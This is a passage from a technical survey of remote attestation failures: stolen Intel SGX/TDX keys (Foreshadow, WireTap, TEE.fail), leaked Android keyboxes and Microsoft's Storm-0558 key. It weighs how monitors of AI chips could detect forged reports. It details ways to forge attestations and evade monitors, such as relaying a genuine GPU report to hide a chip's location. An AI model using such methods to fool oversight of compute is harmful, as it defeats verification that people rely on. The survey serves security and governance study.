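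From 1 September, Intel's service returns GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE for the forged quotes. A verifier that accepts only OK rejects them from that day, but one that also accepts outdated machines can keep accepting them until Intel revokes the key or closes the service. Intel closed its EPID service in April 2025, which ended online checking even for keys it had never revoked.

The status change can take months. On 9 August 2022, Intel disclosed another set of flaws that exposed enclave data. Two months later, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues found that affected machines still had trusted status. Intel had planned to complete the recovery for EPID machines by 7 March 2023, 210 days after disclosure. After the researchers contacted it, Intel moved the date to 29 November 2022 for some machines and to January 2023 for popular servers and desktops.

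The researchers used this gap to attack the Secret Network, a blockchain that processes private transactions in enclaves. They registered a vulnerable server, which passed attestation with trusted status, and extracted the secret from which the network derived its decryption keys. They also extracted the server's attestation key. They expected that a thief could use such a key to join the network with a machine that had no SGX, but they did not report doing so.

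The network could block further vulnerable machines before Intel's status change, because the group named in each quote indicates the processor's architecture and microcode version. Intel does not publish the list that connects groups to machines, but it worked with the researchers and the network to block the affected groups. This stopped new registrations, but anyone who already had the network's secret still had it. The network therefore replaced the secret and had to assume that all its earlier transactions were exposed.

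### Verifiers that accept outdated machines

Verifiers have reason to accept outdated machines because honest owners often cannot update quickly. Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues collected BIOS updates from six manufacturers and found about 173,000 microcode updates in them. About 5,300 of these were the first to fix a known attestation-breaking flaw on a particular device. They measured how long after public disclosure these fixes became available.

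The median manufacturer had a median delay of 52 days. HP was fastest, at 25 days, and Lenovo slowest, at 125. These figures are based on the assumption that every product that could receive a fix had received one by the end of the survey. They measure when an update appeared, not when owners installed it. A verifier that accepted only OK as soon as a flaw became public would have turned away many honest customers for weeks or months.

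CyberLink's program PowerDVD was the only software licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on PCs, and it used an enclave to protect the keys that decrypt the discs. CyberLink's server sent those keys to machines that passed attestation, and the company chose to accept machines with the status GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE.

To test this, the researchers used Foreshadow to extract an attestation key from an unpatched processor. They ran CyberLink's enclave code as an ordinary program and used the stolen key to sign a quote containing the measurements the server expected. The server sent them genuine disc keys, which they used to play a film on a Linux computer without SGX support.

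Intel had fixed Foreshadow years earlier, but TCB recovery did not revoke the key of every unpatched machine. A thief could still find an old machine, extract its key and use it wherever the verifier was lenient. The SGAxe website describes the keys extracted through Foreshadow as long since revoked, which may be true of the keys that the original researchers took.

The forged report showed a valid signature, the right program and an outdated machine. An honest report from a customer with an old BIOS would have had the same status, so CyberLink's server could not use the status to tell the two reports apart. The researchers recommended giving each small group of customers different disc keys. If a pirated film appeared, CyberLink could then trace it to a group and revoke that group's keys.

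The forger had to deceive CyberLink's server only once to obtain the disc keys. A monitored chip has to report repeatedly, so a forger using a stolen key needs its reports to be accepted after every later TCB recovery too. If the monitor rejects outdated reports once the grace period ends, the forger needs a new key from a patched chip, and the attack that extracted the old key may no longer work.

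A recovery could also help a monitor detect a copied identity, if reports identify the chip. Once the genuine chip has updated, its reports show the new version while the thief's still show the old one. If one chip's reports alternate between versions from day to day, a copied key is a likely explanation. An owner who reinstalls an old BIOS would normally cause only one change, back to the old version.

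If the reporter has been replaced, the monitor sees only a machine that stays out of date. For the first few weeks, the operator could plausibly blame a slow manufacturer, because the median delay is 52 days. That excuse weakens once the manufacturer has released the update and other owners of the same model have installed it. The monitor could then ask the operator to update the machine or allow an inspection.

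## WireTap and TEE.fail, 2025: forged quotes from fully updated servers

TCB recovery works against keys stolen through a flaw that Intel can patch. In autumn 2025, researchers used a weakness that no update can fix to steal keys from fully patched servers. With those keys, they forged quotes that received Intel's highest status. Unlike the forgeries of 2018 and 2020, these quotes came with a certificate identifying the server whose key had been stolen.

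### A certificate for each server

Intel's newer attestation scheme, Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), covers SGX enclaves and Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which shields a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others). According to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), the certificate that Intel issues for each machine contains the Platform Provisioning ID (PPID), a number unique to the processor. This certificate normally accompanies every quote.

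A verifier follows three signatures from Intel to the quote.

1. Intel signs the certificate for the server's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK).
2. The server uses the PCK to certify the attestation key of its quoting enclave.
3. The quoting enclave uses the attestation key to sign the quote, which includes the measurement.

A thief who has the PCK can skip the quoting enclave. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues used a stolen PCK to certify attestation keys they had made themselves. They could have made a new key for every fake machine, so a verifier that told machines apart by their attestation keys would have counted each fake as a separate machine. All of them would still have had the same PPID, because Intel's certificate ties the PCK to one server.

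This is the main difference from EPID, the anonymous group-signature scheme that Intel used before.

| | EPID | DCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks a quote | Intel's service | The verifier, or a service it chooses, with certificates and revocation lists from Intel |
| What the check reveals about the signer | The group of processors it belongs to | The server whose key signed |
| A thief poses as 1,000 machines to one verifier | 1,000 quotes that look unrelated, unless the verifier chose linkable quotes in advance | 1,000 quotes with the same PPID |
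| A thief uses the key once with each of 500 verifiers | Intel receives all 500 quotes but cannot link them | Each verifier receives one quote, and Intel may receive none |
| What Intel needs in order to revoke one stolen key | The key itself, or a signature known to come from it | The certificate attached to any forged quote |

A verifier that keeps a list of PPIDs could detect a thief's second fake machine on the day it appears. It could also detect a copied identity if the genuine server and the thief report from different networks. Sakurai adds that the PPID stays the same when an update gives the server new keys, so the verifier doesn't have to start its list again after each TCB recovery.

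A repeated PPID doesn't prove theft, because one server can run many protected virtual machines, and each can request quotes. Twenty quotes under one PPID in a morning might come from twenty different customers. A monitor would need to know how many virtual machines the server can hold, or require exactly one check-in per server.

Intel received every quote under EPID, but under DCAP there may be no one who does. Each verifier can now sort its own quotes by machine, and verifiers could pool their lists of PPIDs to find a key that someone was using in several places. That would reduce privacy somewhat, since the lists would show which services each server's owner uses.

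### What the forged quotes achieved

WireTap became public on 30 September 2025 and TEE.fail on 28 October. Both attacks recover secret keys by observing encrypted memory traffic on a server that the attacker can physically access. The equipment for each cost less than $1,000. Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work put the price of a comparable set-up at around $170,000.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 survey by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, gives the time needed as under 45 minutes for WireTap and about 15 minutes for TEE.fail. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, the general term for protected areas such as enclaves and TDX virtual machines.)

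The WireTap attack worked against SGX on Intel's third-generation Xeon server processors, and Intel's own verification library accepted the forged quotes. The researchers used one to join the test network of Secret Network, the blockchain whose decryption keys an earlier team had extracted in 2022. Their fake node received the network's seed, the secret from which those keys are derived. Joining took only one forged quote, so there was no pattern of reports that could have revealed the forgery.

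TEE.fail extended the method to newer Xeon processors and to TDX. The servers had the status UpToDate, the DCAP counterpart of OK under EPID. Chuang and colleagues believe they were the first to fully extract an attestation key from a TDX machine with that status. With the key, they could sign SGX or TDX reports for software that ran without any protection.

TEE.fail examines what forged quotes would mean for BuilderNet, a system that handles millions of dollars a month and in which several operators assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions inside TDX virtual machines. A dishonest operator could copy the system's configuration secrets and trade ahead of users' transactions undetected. BuilderNet admits only approved network addresses, but this operator already has one. The PPID wouldn't expose the operator either, since it would belong to the server that BuilderNet expects to hear from. This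 is close to a replaced reporter, which a certificate for each server doesn't expose.

The same equipment also worked on AMD servers. Chuang and colleagues used it to extract signing keys from a program inside an AMD-protected virtual machine, but they did not report stealing AMD's attestation key or forging an AMD report.

### A quote that no genuine machine would produce

According to the Ritual survey, one of the forged TDX quotes contained nonsensical measurements and still verified as UpToDate. As under EPID, the status covers only the platform, so the program's measurements did not affect it.

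A verifier that compared the measurements with trusted reference values would have rejected the nonsensical quote, because its values could not match any approved program's. The comparison takes more work for TDX than for SGX. According to *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of how projects build software for TEEs, an SGX quote has one measurement of the program, whereas TDX has five measurement registers, four of which can change while the virtual machine runs.

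Even a verifier without a list of approved programs might have become suspicious of a measurement with an obvious pattern, such as repeated digits. A measurement is a hash, and nobody can feasibly write a program whose hash is a chosen pattern, so such a value would suggest that a forger had typed it in.

Comparing a quote's measurements with the expected ones stops the researchers' demonstration and careless forgeries, but not a serious attempt. The expected measurements are often public, and someone with the key can copy them into a forged quote.

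The researchers' forged quote passed a check on a test network by software from Automata, a company that verifies DCAP quotes on blockchains. The Ritual survey counts 11 live blockchains that have this software. Some projects that use it also add their own lists of approved measurements, restrict network addresses, or make operators post a deposit that they lose if they cheat. Projects that relied on the signature and status alone would have admitted anyone who had a stolen key.

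### GPU evidence from another computer

In the part of TEE.fail most relevant to AI chips, Chuang and colleagues attacked dstack, a toolkit from Phala for running applications in TDX virtual machines, some of them with NVIDIA GPUs. The attack did not involve a stolen GPU key. A user of a GPU application receives an Intel quote for the virtual machine and an NVIDIA attestation for the GPU.

The researchers forged the Intel quote with a key they had stolen. For the GPU, they presented a genuine attestation from a different computer, and both passed. They then ran two applications, a programming notebook and a front end for a language model, with no TEE protection. Users would still have seen valid evidence for both the processor and the GPU.

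The design flaw, according to Goodin (2025) in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, is that NVIDIA's attestation reports are not bound to the particular virtual machine that the GPU protects. Every check described earlier for a single GPU report could succeed, because the signature, certificates and firmware were all genuine. A fresh nonce would not have helped, because the server that receives it can forward it to another computer and return that computer's signed answer.

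To prevent this, the Intel quote and the GPU report would each have to contain a value that ties it to the other.

1. The protected virtual machine creates a new key pair and uses it to set up an encrypted connection to the GPU.
2. The virtual machine puts a hash of its public key in the Intel quote.
3. The GPU puts a hash of the public key at the other end of its connection in the report that it signs.
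4. The verifier accepts the two pieces of evidence only if the hashes match.

The GPU has to take the hash from the connection itself. If the host could supply it, a GPU on another continent would sign whatever hash it received.

A forger with the stolen Intel key could still defeat this binding by connecting a real GPU to an unprotected program and signing an Intel quote with the matching hash. But the forger would have to dedicate a GPU to the deception instead of borrowing a report from one in use elsewhere. A monitor can get part of this benefit today by checking whether the same GPU identifier appears behind two servers, though this check would miss a borrowed GPU that reports for no other server.

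The flaw also lets an operator hide a monitored GPU's location without a stolen key. The operator could move the GPU to an undeclared site and leave the server behind. The server can then forward each nonce to the new site, where the GPU signs it. If the GPU still runs approved firmware, everything in its report is true, and the monitor is wrong only about where the GPU is.

### Physical attacks and the vendors' threat models

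In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel said the research did not change its earlier position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigations. Both companies published on the day of disclosure.

According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that microcode cannot change how existing processors encrypt memory. TCB recovery depends on distinguishing patched machines from unpatched ones, and no machine has a patch for this flaw. A later update for an unrelated flaw would give the server new keys and eventually lower the status of the stolen key, but a thief who still had the server could extract a new key in the same way.

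The vendors' position is reasonable for the customers they have in mind, who rent servers from a large cloud company and trust its physical security. Goodin lists AI, finance and defence contracting among the fields that rely on TEEs, and many users in those fields rent this way. But blockchain networks often let anyone with a valid quote join from anywhere. They adopted TEEs to avoid having to trust the operator, who has physical access to the server.

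Anyone monitoring AI chips would be in the same position as the blockchain networks if they suspected the operator. *Attestable Audit* (2026), which proposes a way to audit proprietary software inside TEEs, responds to TEE.fail by recommending that a neutral third party host the auditing machines. That is sound advice for an auditing program, which can run anywhere. But a monitored GPU has to run where its operator uses it, so the advice applies to GPUs only if the operator rents space or machines from someone else who controls access to the building.

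### How the networks responded

Before WireTap became public, Secret Network used a software upgrade to stop accepting new nodes, list the known and trusted ones, and replace its seed. The researchers had told the network that they took data only from its test network. It had no evidence that anyone else had found the technique, but it replaced the seed in case someone had.

In principle, DCAP would have allowed a search for such a person. A network that had stored the certificates from past registrations could check whether several nodes shared a PPID. The search would miss a thief who had joined only once, which was enough to obtain the seed.

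Secret Network next planned to admit new nodes by a vote. Nodes on Microsoft's Azure cloud would be exempt, because Azure adds its own signed evidence that a machine is in its data centres. By the 2026 Ritual survey, Azure nodes could join without individual approval, while other nodes needed a vote or a place on the list.

Phala (2025) responded to WireTap by shutting down its SGX machines and moving to TDX and NVIDIA's confidential computing. It described TDX as "hardened against physical bus-level attacks". TEE.fail broke TDX 28 days later. Phala (2025) then argued that attestation proves what is running but not where it runs or who can touch the machine. It said its servers were in professionally managed data centres and it had tied each one to a unique hardware identifier.

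Oasis, another blockchain network, had more protection outside the hardware. Nodes that manage its keys need approval by a vote, and for some roles an operator must have staked at least five million of the network's tokens. Oasis can also quickly update its blacklist of processors, and it regularly replaces its encryption keys so that a thief cannot use a new key to read old transactions.

The Ritual survey found that every network that published a response either already had admission rules beyond attestation or added them afterwards. These rules limit who can usefully send a forged quote, but none of the networks claimed to have become better at recognising one.

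### Revoking the bot's certificate

The TEE.fail researchers, like those behind SGAxe, set up a bot that produced forged quotes on request. Intel revoked the bot's certificate and asked verifiers to check that their copy of the revocation list was dated after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November 2025, 12 days after the public disclosure. By comparison, the SGAxe bot's key stayed trusted for a month.

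With DCAP, the certificate in any of the bot's quotes identified one server, so Intel could reject that server's SGX and TDX quotes without affecting honest machines. Under EPID, blocking the bot would have burdened its whole group of processors.

The sample verification program that came with the bot still accepted the forged quotes, because it used a stored copy of the old list. A monitor that checks for revocations once a month could likewise accept forgeries for most of a month after Intel issued a revocation.

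As with SGAxe, the researchers had announced the theft, so the delay is a poor guide to detection. Intel invites anyone who suspects misuse of a genuine key to report it, so it relies on verifiers to suspect misuse first.

### Registries of machines in known places

Nobody can patch the servers, so much of the work in 2026 has gone into proving who controls them, which ordinary attestation can't do. For example, Google publishes the firmware it uses for TDX virtual machines. The Ritual survey points out that someone could run this firmware on a server in a basement and get a quote that looks exactly like one from a Google data centre.

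The proposed remedy is a list of processors that a trusted organisation has in its buildings. Suppose a thief buys a used server, extracts its key and poses as a machine in a bank's data centre. The forged quote has a valid signature, but its certificate contains the used server's identifier, which isn't on the bank's list. The thief can't substitute a listed identifier, because Intel's certificate ties the stolen key to the original one. The verifier rejects the quote without having to recognise it as a forgery.

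Several organisations have built versions of this.

**Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)** are an Intel scheme in which a server's owner signs a statement that it owns the machine with a certain Platform Instance Identity (PIID). The verifier then looks for the same PIID in the quote's evidence. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, July 2026) sets out the format. Intel has released open-source tools, beginning with one that reads the identifiers, according to Benny_Intel's post *Platform Ownership Endorsements* on the company's forum.

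**TEE Anchor**, Sakurai's design, works in much the same way but also supports AMD and Arm processors. In tests, it added about five milliseconds to verifying an Intel quote. An organisation that suspects one of its servers can revoke that server's entry without waiting for the chip's maker to investigate.

Secret Network, Phala, Near, Oasis and Nillion announced an alliance called Proof of Cloud as TEE.fail became public, according to Secret Network's *Secret Labs Response to TEE.fail DDR5 Vulnerability*. Its members verify where one another's servers are. At the time of the Ritual survey, people did this by inspecting the hardware one processor at a time, and the public could not yet query the registry. The alliance had planned cryptographic checks and continuous monitoring but had deployed neither.

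A registry entry records where a machine was when someone last checked. *Mind the Gap*, an analysis by Flashbots, the company behind several TDX services on Ethereum, describes a thief who carries a listed server out of the building and restarts it. Unless someone resets the server, it keeps its PIID and can continue to produce quotes that seem to come from the data centre. Those quotes will pass verification until the endorsement expires or the owner acts. Endorsements made with Intel's tool last five years by default, and the format has no built-in way to revoke a single one. Bronk and colleagues advise owners to choose shorter periods.

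Resetting a server creates a different problem for a monitor that counts reports by machine, because the server receives a new PIID and so looks like a new machine. The new PIID also cancels the server's old endorsements, as an owner would want before selling it. The processor also has a permanent identifier, but Intel's tool reads it from the server's registration record, not from quotes, so the monitor would have to insist on seeing that record after every reset.

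*Proof of Cloud* (2025), a research paper, describes Data Center Execution Assurance, a method the alliance plans to adopt. It adds evidence from a second chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which many servers contain and which keeps a signed record of the software that started the machine. The virtual machine's quote includes a hash of the TPM's public key, and the cloud provider vouches for the TPM, so evidence from two different computers doesn't match. NVIDIA's GPU and its host lacked this kind of link. Flashbots adds that if the verifier challenges both chips at once and limits the response time, a relay over a long distance becomes noticeable.

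All these schemes rely on the organisation that endorses the machine. Flashbots warns that a dishonest data-centre operator could hand over listed servers without resetting them, or attack them on the premises. Sakurai excludes attackers with physical access to the endorsing organisation's own machines. A monitor would therefore need endorsements from a party that controls physical access to the servers and is not the operator it suspects. An operator who could open a listed server and extract its key would still send quotes with the right identifier, from the right network, at the highest status.

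## Leaked Android attestation keys: forged device reports in daily use

The researchers who stole Intel's attestation keys announced the thefts, so Intel did not have to detect them. People who use leaked Android keys have good reason to hide it, and some of them are misreporting the condition of their own phones. Google, which develops Android, has to distinguish the forged reports from genuine ones or wait for someone to point out the leak.

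### What a phone reports

An Android phone keeps cryptographic keys in protected hardware. An app can create a key there and later use it to prove that a message came from the same phone. At first, a remote server could not reliably check that a key was in hardware, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation*. Android 7.0 introduced key attestation to solve this, and Google made it mandatory with Android 8.0.

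The server sends a fresh challenge. The phone creates a key and signs a certificate for it with its attestation key. The certificate also describes the phone's software. A-SIT Plus, an Austrian company that makes attestation software, recommends that servers check whether the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, is locked and whether the phone started a verified operating system. A locked bootloader loads only software with a signature the phone trusts. An owner who unlocks it can install a different system or take full control of the existing one, but a genuine report will then show that the phone is unlocked.

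App developers can check these certificates themselves or leave the job to Google's Play Integrity service. *AttestLens* (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026) describes how the phone sends evidence to Google's servers, which return a signed verdict for the app's own server. Play Integrity appeared in 2022 and replaced SafetyNet, which Google shut down in January 2025. In May 2025, Google began basing all verdicts for phones with Android 13 or later on hardware attestation, a change that Elliott (2024) announced in *Making the Play Integrity API faster, more resilient, and more private*. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* defines the verdicts as follows.

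| Verdict | What it requires on Android 13 or later |
|---|---|
| meets-basic-integrity | Key attestation from a physical Android device, whose bootloader may be unlocked |
| meets-device-integrity | A locked bootloader and a certified operating system from the manufacturer |
| meets-strong-integrity | All of the above, and security updates from the past year |

Google estimated that the update requirement would reduce "strong" verdicts by about 14.5%. Many of the phones that lost the verdict presumably belonged to honest people with old software, whom CyberLink had been reluctant to turn away.

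Many apps never request a report. MacDonald and Herwig examined 125,421 apps, downloaded in April 2025, and found that about 90% referred to neither Play Integrity nor SafetyNet. Of the banking apps that referred to at least one, about three quarters used only SafetyNet, which had already closed. *KeyDroid* (2025) found that apps requested attestation for only 0.98% of the keys they created. But the apps that do check reports may use them for important decisions. Google's *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026) proposes hardware attestation as evidence that governments could use when issuing digital identity documents to a phone.

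### One key for 100,000 phones

When Google introduced attestation keys, it gave them to manufacturers, who installed the same key on a whole batch of phones. Unplugged's *Keys and credentials*, a copy of Google's compatibility rules, requires enough phones to share a key that nobody can use it to identify a device. A manufacturer could comply by giving every phone of a model the same key, and could switch to a new key after each 100,000 units. A model that sold 300,000 units might therefore have three keys.

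Intel's group signatures served the same purpose, but each processor had its own key, so Intel could block a single stolen one. Phones in an Android batch share one private key, so no cryptographic test can tell a forger's copy from a phone's.

A leaked batch key is therefore a copied identity with a very large number of honest reporters. Suppose each of 100,000 phones sends one report on an average day. If they report independently and at random, the daily total has a standard deviation of about

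$$\sqrt{100{,}000} \approx 316.$$

A hundred forged reports a day would be too few to notice amid this variation. A thousand would exceed three standard deviations, but might still not stand out because real totals also vary with weekends, holidays and app updates. If each phone had its own key, a single forger who reported as often as the phone would double that key's total.

### Who uses the leaked keys

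Keys have leaked when manufacturers or their suppliers failed to protect the installation files, which people who trade them call keyboxes. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* points out that many manufacturers encrypted these files so that a copy was useless without the phone it was meant for. A factory-installed key is therefore not necessarily one that could be leaked.

A-SIT Plus describes three groups that might want leaked keys. Criminals who spread malware widely have little use for them, because they would need a constant supply of unrevoked keys and would have to avoid overusing each one, and phishing is cheaper. An attacker with a particular target may find a leaked key useful as part of a larger operation. The third group is people who have modified their own phones and want an app to accept those phones.

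These owners are the closest parallel to an operator who forges reports about its own AI chips. They control the device, know its real condition, and want a remote party to believe something else. They also have no reason to report the leak, since revoking the key would lock them out again.

Some of these owners only want to run an independent version of Android. GrapheneOS, one such system, publishes a list of apps that use Play Integrity to exclude its users. In *Google's new remote attestation scheme*, Doctorow (July 2026) criticised an experimental Google feature that would let companies use reCAPTCHA to block people with independent versions of Android. If many websites adopt it, more owners will have a motive to forge reports.

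Some owners of such phones can pass without lying. GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide* explains that a phone's hardware can truthfully report that it runs GrapheneOS with a locked bootloader. App developers who check the attestation themselves can choose to accept this. That would remove one reason to use a leaked key, but it wouldn't stop fraudsters or owners who want full control of the system. The security company Licel reports that criminals use leaked keys to get through banks' online identity checks.

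### How Google finds out

Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* mentions several ways in which leaks are discovered. Sometimes people post keys on social media or other public sites, and security researchers also report leaks directly. Google also analyses attestation data "in the wild", the only one of these methods that relies on the device reports themselves.

Google does not explain what it looks for in the data, but Elliott writes that Play Integrity can change its verdicts when there is evidence of "excessive activity or key compromise". A-SIT Plus observes that Google often acts quickly once people start to reuse a key at scale. A sudden rise in a key's use is an obvious sign. Since manufacturers assigned keys to particular models, Google could also look for a key that signs reports about the wrong model, or one whose use suddenly rises in a country where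 few people bought that phone. A careful forger could avoid the model check by copying the right model's details.

The forgers' habits probably help Google most in finding leaked keys. Sellers make money by selling the same key to many people, and each buyer adds to the number of reports signed with it. Investigators can also look at what sellers advertise. Someone who keeps a key private and uses it on one phone doesn't produce an unusual number of reports or advertise the key publicly. An operator forging reports from a small number of AI chips would behave more like this person than like the sellers.

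When Google suspects a key, it can change Play Integrity's verdicts, which affects every app that uses the service and requires no work from developers. It can also add the certificate's serial number to a public revocation list, which every other verifier is supposed to check. A verifier that examines attestations itself doesn't receive Play Integrity's verdicts, so it could go on accepting a key that Play Integrity already rejects.

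### How long a leaked key works

The public list is not enough to answer this question. Each entry has a serial number and a status, either revoked or suspended, and may include a reason, a comment and the certificate's expiry date. The format has no field for when the key leaked, when Google found out, or when Google revoked it. Someone who saved the list every day could work out the revocation dates, but not the other two.

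Google's documentation does not give the number of revoked keys either. Anyone can download the list and count the entries, but the total would be hard to interpret because one leaked file may contain several certificates, and one certificate may cover 100,000 phones or more. The count could also miss old leaks, since Google's format allows expired certificates to be removed.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the time from leak to revocation, or even one Android case with dates for both. The available estimates use different starting points.

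Google writes that revocation typically follows "within several days of discovery", which excludes the time before Google learned of the leak. A-SIT Plus cites reports by people who modify phones, who say that traded keys commonly last "days to a couple of weeks" once they become visible at scale. It advises readers to treat these reports as anecdotes. The reports also cover only keys that enough people used to attract attention.

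Licel's *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (2026) gives a much longer figure. Licel claims to see malicious use of leaked keys two months earlier on average, apparently meaning two months before Google revokes them. This is weak evidence because Licel sells access to this information and does not disclose how many keys it counted or how it identified them. But it does not necessarily contradict Google's figure. If Licel notices a key in January and Google discovers it in March, Google can revoke it within days of discovering it and still be two months behind Licel.

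Sellers advertise some keys as good for months or years. A-SIT Plus is sceptical, and many buyers find that their key is already revoked or soon will be. But none of these estimates would include a key that one careful person has used for three years, because nobody else would know about it.

### The cost to honest owners

Revoking a batch key also blocks every legitimate phone that shares it. If 200 people forge reports with a leaked key that 100,000 phones share, revocation affects 500 legitimate phones for every forger. XDA Developers' *Google's Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13* notes that owners then lose access to services that depend on attestation, such as digital car keys. They can do little about it, and Google's *Check & fix Play Protect certification status* advises owners of certified phones that still fail after the suggested fixes to contact the manufacturer.

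Google has become more cautious about revoking keys. When it announced the revocation list, Google (2019) wrote that affected keys "must be immediately revoked". Under its current policy, Google usually waits if it can securely give the affected phones new keys, and it considers how many phones a revocation would affect. Large batches thus help a forger both by hiding the forged reports and by giving Google a reason to delay revocation after it has found them.

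After a revocation, Play Integrity might still let an honest owner use an app, because Google can issue a temporary verdict based on other signals when hardware evidence is unavailable. However, these signals are weaker evidence than the attestation they replace.

A company can face the same problem with unsold stock. The Hacker News' *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key* (2026) covers a breach at Keystone, which makes devices that store cryptocurrency keys. The stolen key let counterfeit devices pass as genuine, and Keystone decided to destroy 18,835 of its own devices.

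Revoking keys should be less disruptive for AI chips, because revoking one NVIDIA GPU's key would disable reporting from that GPU alone. A monitor would face the same problem as Google only if it had to revoke a key higher in the certificate chain.

### Certificates that last two months

Google's replacement for factory keys is remote key provisioning. Bires (2022), in *Upgrading Android Attestation*, describes how it works.

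1. In the factory, each phone generates a permanent key pair of its own. The private key stays in the phone's secure hardware, and the manufacturer sends the public key to Google.
2. When the owner first connects the phone to the internet, it generates a set of attestation keys and asks Google to certify them. It signs the request with its permanent key.
3. Google's servers check the request against the public keys from the factories and return certificates, which are generally valid for up to two months.
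4. The phone uses a different attestation key for each app. It requests more certificates when the old ones expire or it runs out of keys.

Factories no longer handle secret attestation keys, so they can't leak them. Micay, a developer of GrapheneOS, notes that a phone also no longer shares its key with at least 100,000 others. Google can therefore revoke one phone's key without blocking other phones.

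A thief who copies one of the new attestation keys can use it for two months at most, or one month on average if the theft happens at a random point in a two-month certificate's life. This limit helps little against keys that are traded openly, since Google may revoke those within weeks anyway. It helps more against keys that are used quietly, because a stolen factory key could have worked for years without attracting suspicion, whereas a new one stops working even if nobody notices the theft.

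NVIDIA's GPU certificates, by contrast, are valid until the year 9999. If they expired every two months, a forger would have to keep renewing a stolen identity, and the monitor could refuse the renewal until someone had inspected the chip.

### What remote provisioning leaves open

Google's statement that leaks affect only the older system is true of leaks from factories, but a thief might still extract keys from a phone, a danger Google acknowledged in 2019. The permanent key would be the most valuable to steal because, by Bires's description, its holder could sign requests for new certificates as if they were the phone, and the two-month limit would no longer stop them.

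Google could notice some of these thefts from the certificate requests. If 500 people used copies of one permanent key, the phone it belonged to would appear to request far more certificates than an ordinary phone. But if the owner extracted the key, switched off the original phone and renewed at the normal rate, the requests would look ordinary. Short-lived certificates don't reveal a replaced reporter like this one. Google can stop issuing certificates to phones with compromised software, but only after it learns of the compromise.

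Privacy protections make the search harder. Google separated its servers so that the one that checks a phone's permanent key does not see the attestation keys in the request. Bires writes that Google therefore cannot trace an attestation key back to the phone that requested it. If Google finds a forged report, it can revoke the certificate behind it, but the report alone should not lead Google to the permanent key, and a forger who has that key could request another certificate. A monitor of AI chips would have less need to protect anyone's anonymity and could record which certificates it issued to each chip.

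Remote provisioning also can't prevent a genuine phone from answering on behalf of something else. Google warns that it cannot guarantee that a phone receiving only the basic verdict "is not acting as a proxy", for example for a simulated Android device. Like the borrowed GPU report in TEE.fail, this deception requires no stolen key.

### Old and new phones in 2026

Remote provisioning took longer to become universal than Google had planned. Bires announced in 2022 that Android 13 would require it. Google's current documentation describes it as optional under Android 15, though A-SIT Plus lists it as mandatory from that version. Phones that launch with Android 16 support only remote provisioning. Older phones with factory keys remain in use, and some of those keys may leak, if they haven't already.

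In 2026 Google also introduced a new root certificate, the certificate at the top of an attestation chain. Remotely provisioned phones began to receive certificates under the new root in February and were due to use it exclusively by 10 April. Phones with factory keys can't switch to the new root, so verifiers have to trust both. Bayton's *Key attestation root certificate change* warned that a verifier without the new root would reject most modern phones after the April deadline. A sudden rise in failed attestations that month could therefore have come from an outdated verifier rather than from forgery.

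The change lets verifiers sort reports by root. Certificates from remote provisioning last up to two months, so the last ones under the old root should have expired by about mid-June. Since then, a valid report under the old root has most likely come from a phone with a factory key, or from someone with a copy of such a key. A bank could accept these reports for checking a balance but ask for more evidence before a large transfer. A-SIT Plus considers it reasonable to require remote provisioning where the stakes are high, but a bank that required it for everything would turn away customers with older phones.

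A service that checks the same phone repeatedly can also use a method that GrapheneOS recommends and calls pinning. At first contact, the service records a key unique to that phone, and it requires the same key at every later check. A batch key leaked from another phone then can't be used to impersonate it. However, an owner who uses a leaked key at first contact can still register a false identity. A monitor of AI chips could reduce this risk by having an inspector present when it enrols each chip, but an owner might still extract the chip's own key afterwards.

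## Storm-0558, 2023: a stolen Microsoft key noticed from access logs

Google searches its own data for leaked Android keys, but the first sign of a stolen key can also come from someone who doesn't know about the theft. In June 2023, the US Department of State noticed an unexpected application reading its email and told Microsoft, which runs the email service. Ten days later, Microsoft discovered that intruders were forging login tokens with one of its signing keys.

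Microsoft named the intruders Storm-0558 and believes they are a China-based espionage group. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government officials and private experts that questioned Microsoft and some of the victims.

### Tokens that Microsoft never issued

A login token is a signed statement that its holder may act as a particular user. Normally, Microsoft's identity system issues a token when the user signs in, and the mail service checks the signature before opening the mailbox. The token serves as the attestation, and the mail service is the verifier. Someone with the private key can create and sign a token for any user on their own computer. According to *Compromised Microsoft Key*, by the cloud security company Wiz, a token forged this way leaves no issuance record that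 customers could check.

The stolen key belonged to the system for personal accounts, such as those on Outlook.com. Microsoft signs tokens for organisations with separate keys, so Exchange Online, its mail service for organisations, should have rejected the forgeries. But in 2018 Microsoft had begun publishing both kinds of public key on a common list. According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), the mail system switched to that list in 2022, and its developers wrongly assumed that a software library would check whether each key was of the right kind. The Board concluded that Storm-0558 could have opened essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

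### From the key's creation to its removal

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 April 2016 | Microsoft issues the key's certificate |
| March 2021 | Microsoft plans to retire the key but postpones it |
| 4 April 2021 | The certificate expires, but the key stays on Microsoft's list of trusted keys |
| 15 May 2023 | First known use of forged tokens |
| 15 June 2023 | State notices unusual access to its mailboxes |
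| 16 June 2023 | State's alert rule fires several times, and State contacts Microsoft |
| 26 June 2023 | Microsoft identifies the stolen key |
| 27 June 2023 | Microsoft's web mail service stops accepting tokens signed with the key |
| 29 June 2023 | Microsoft finishes replacing the key |
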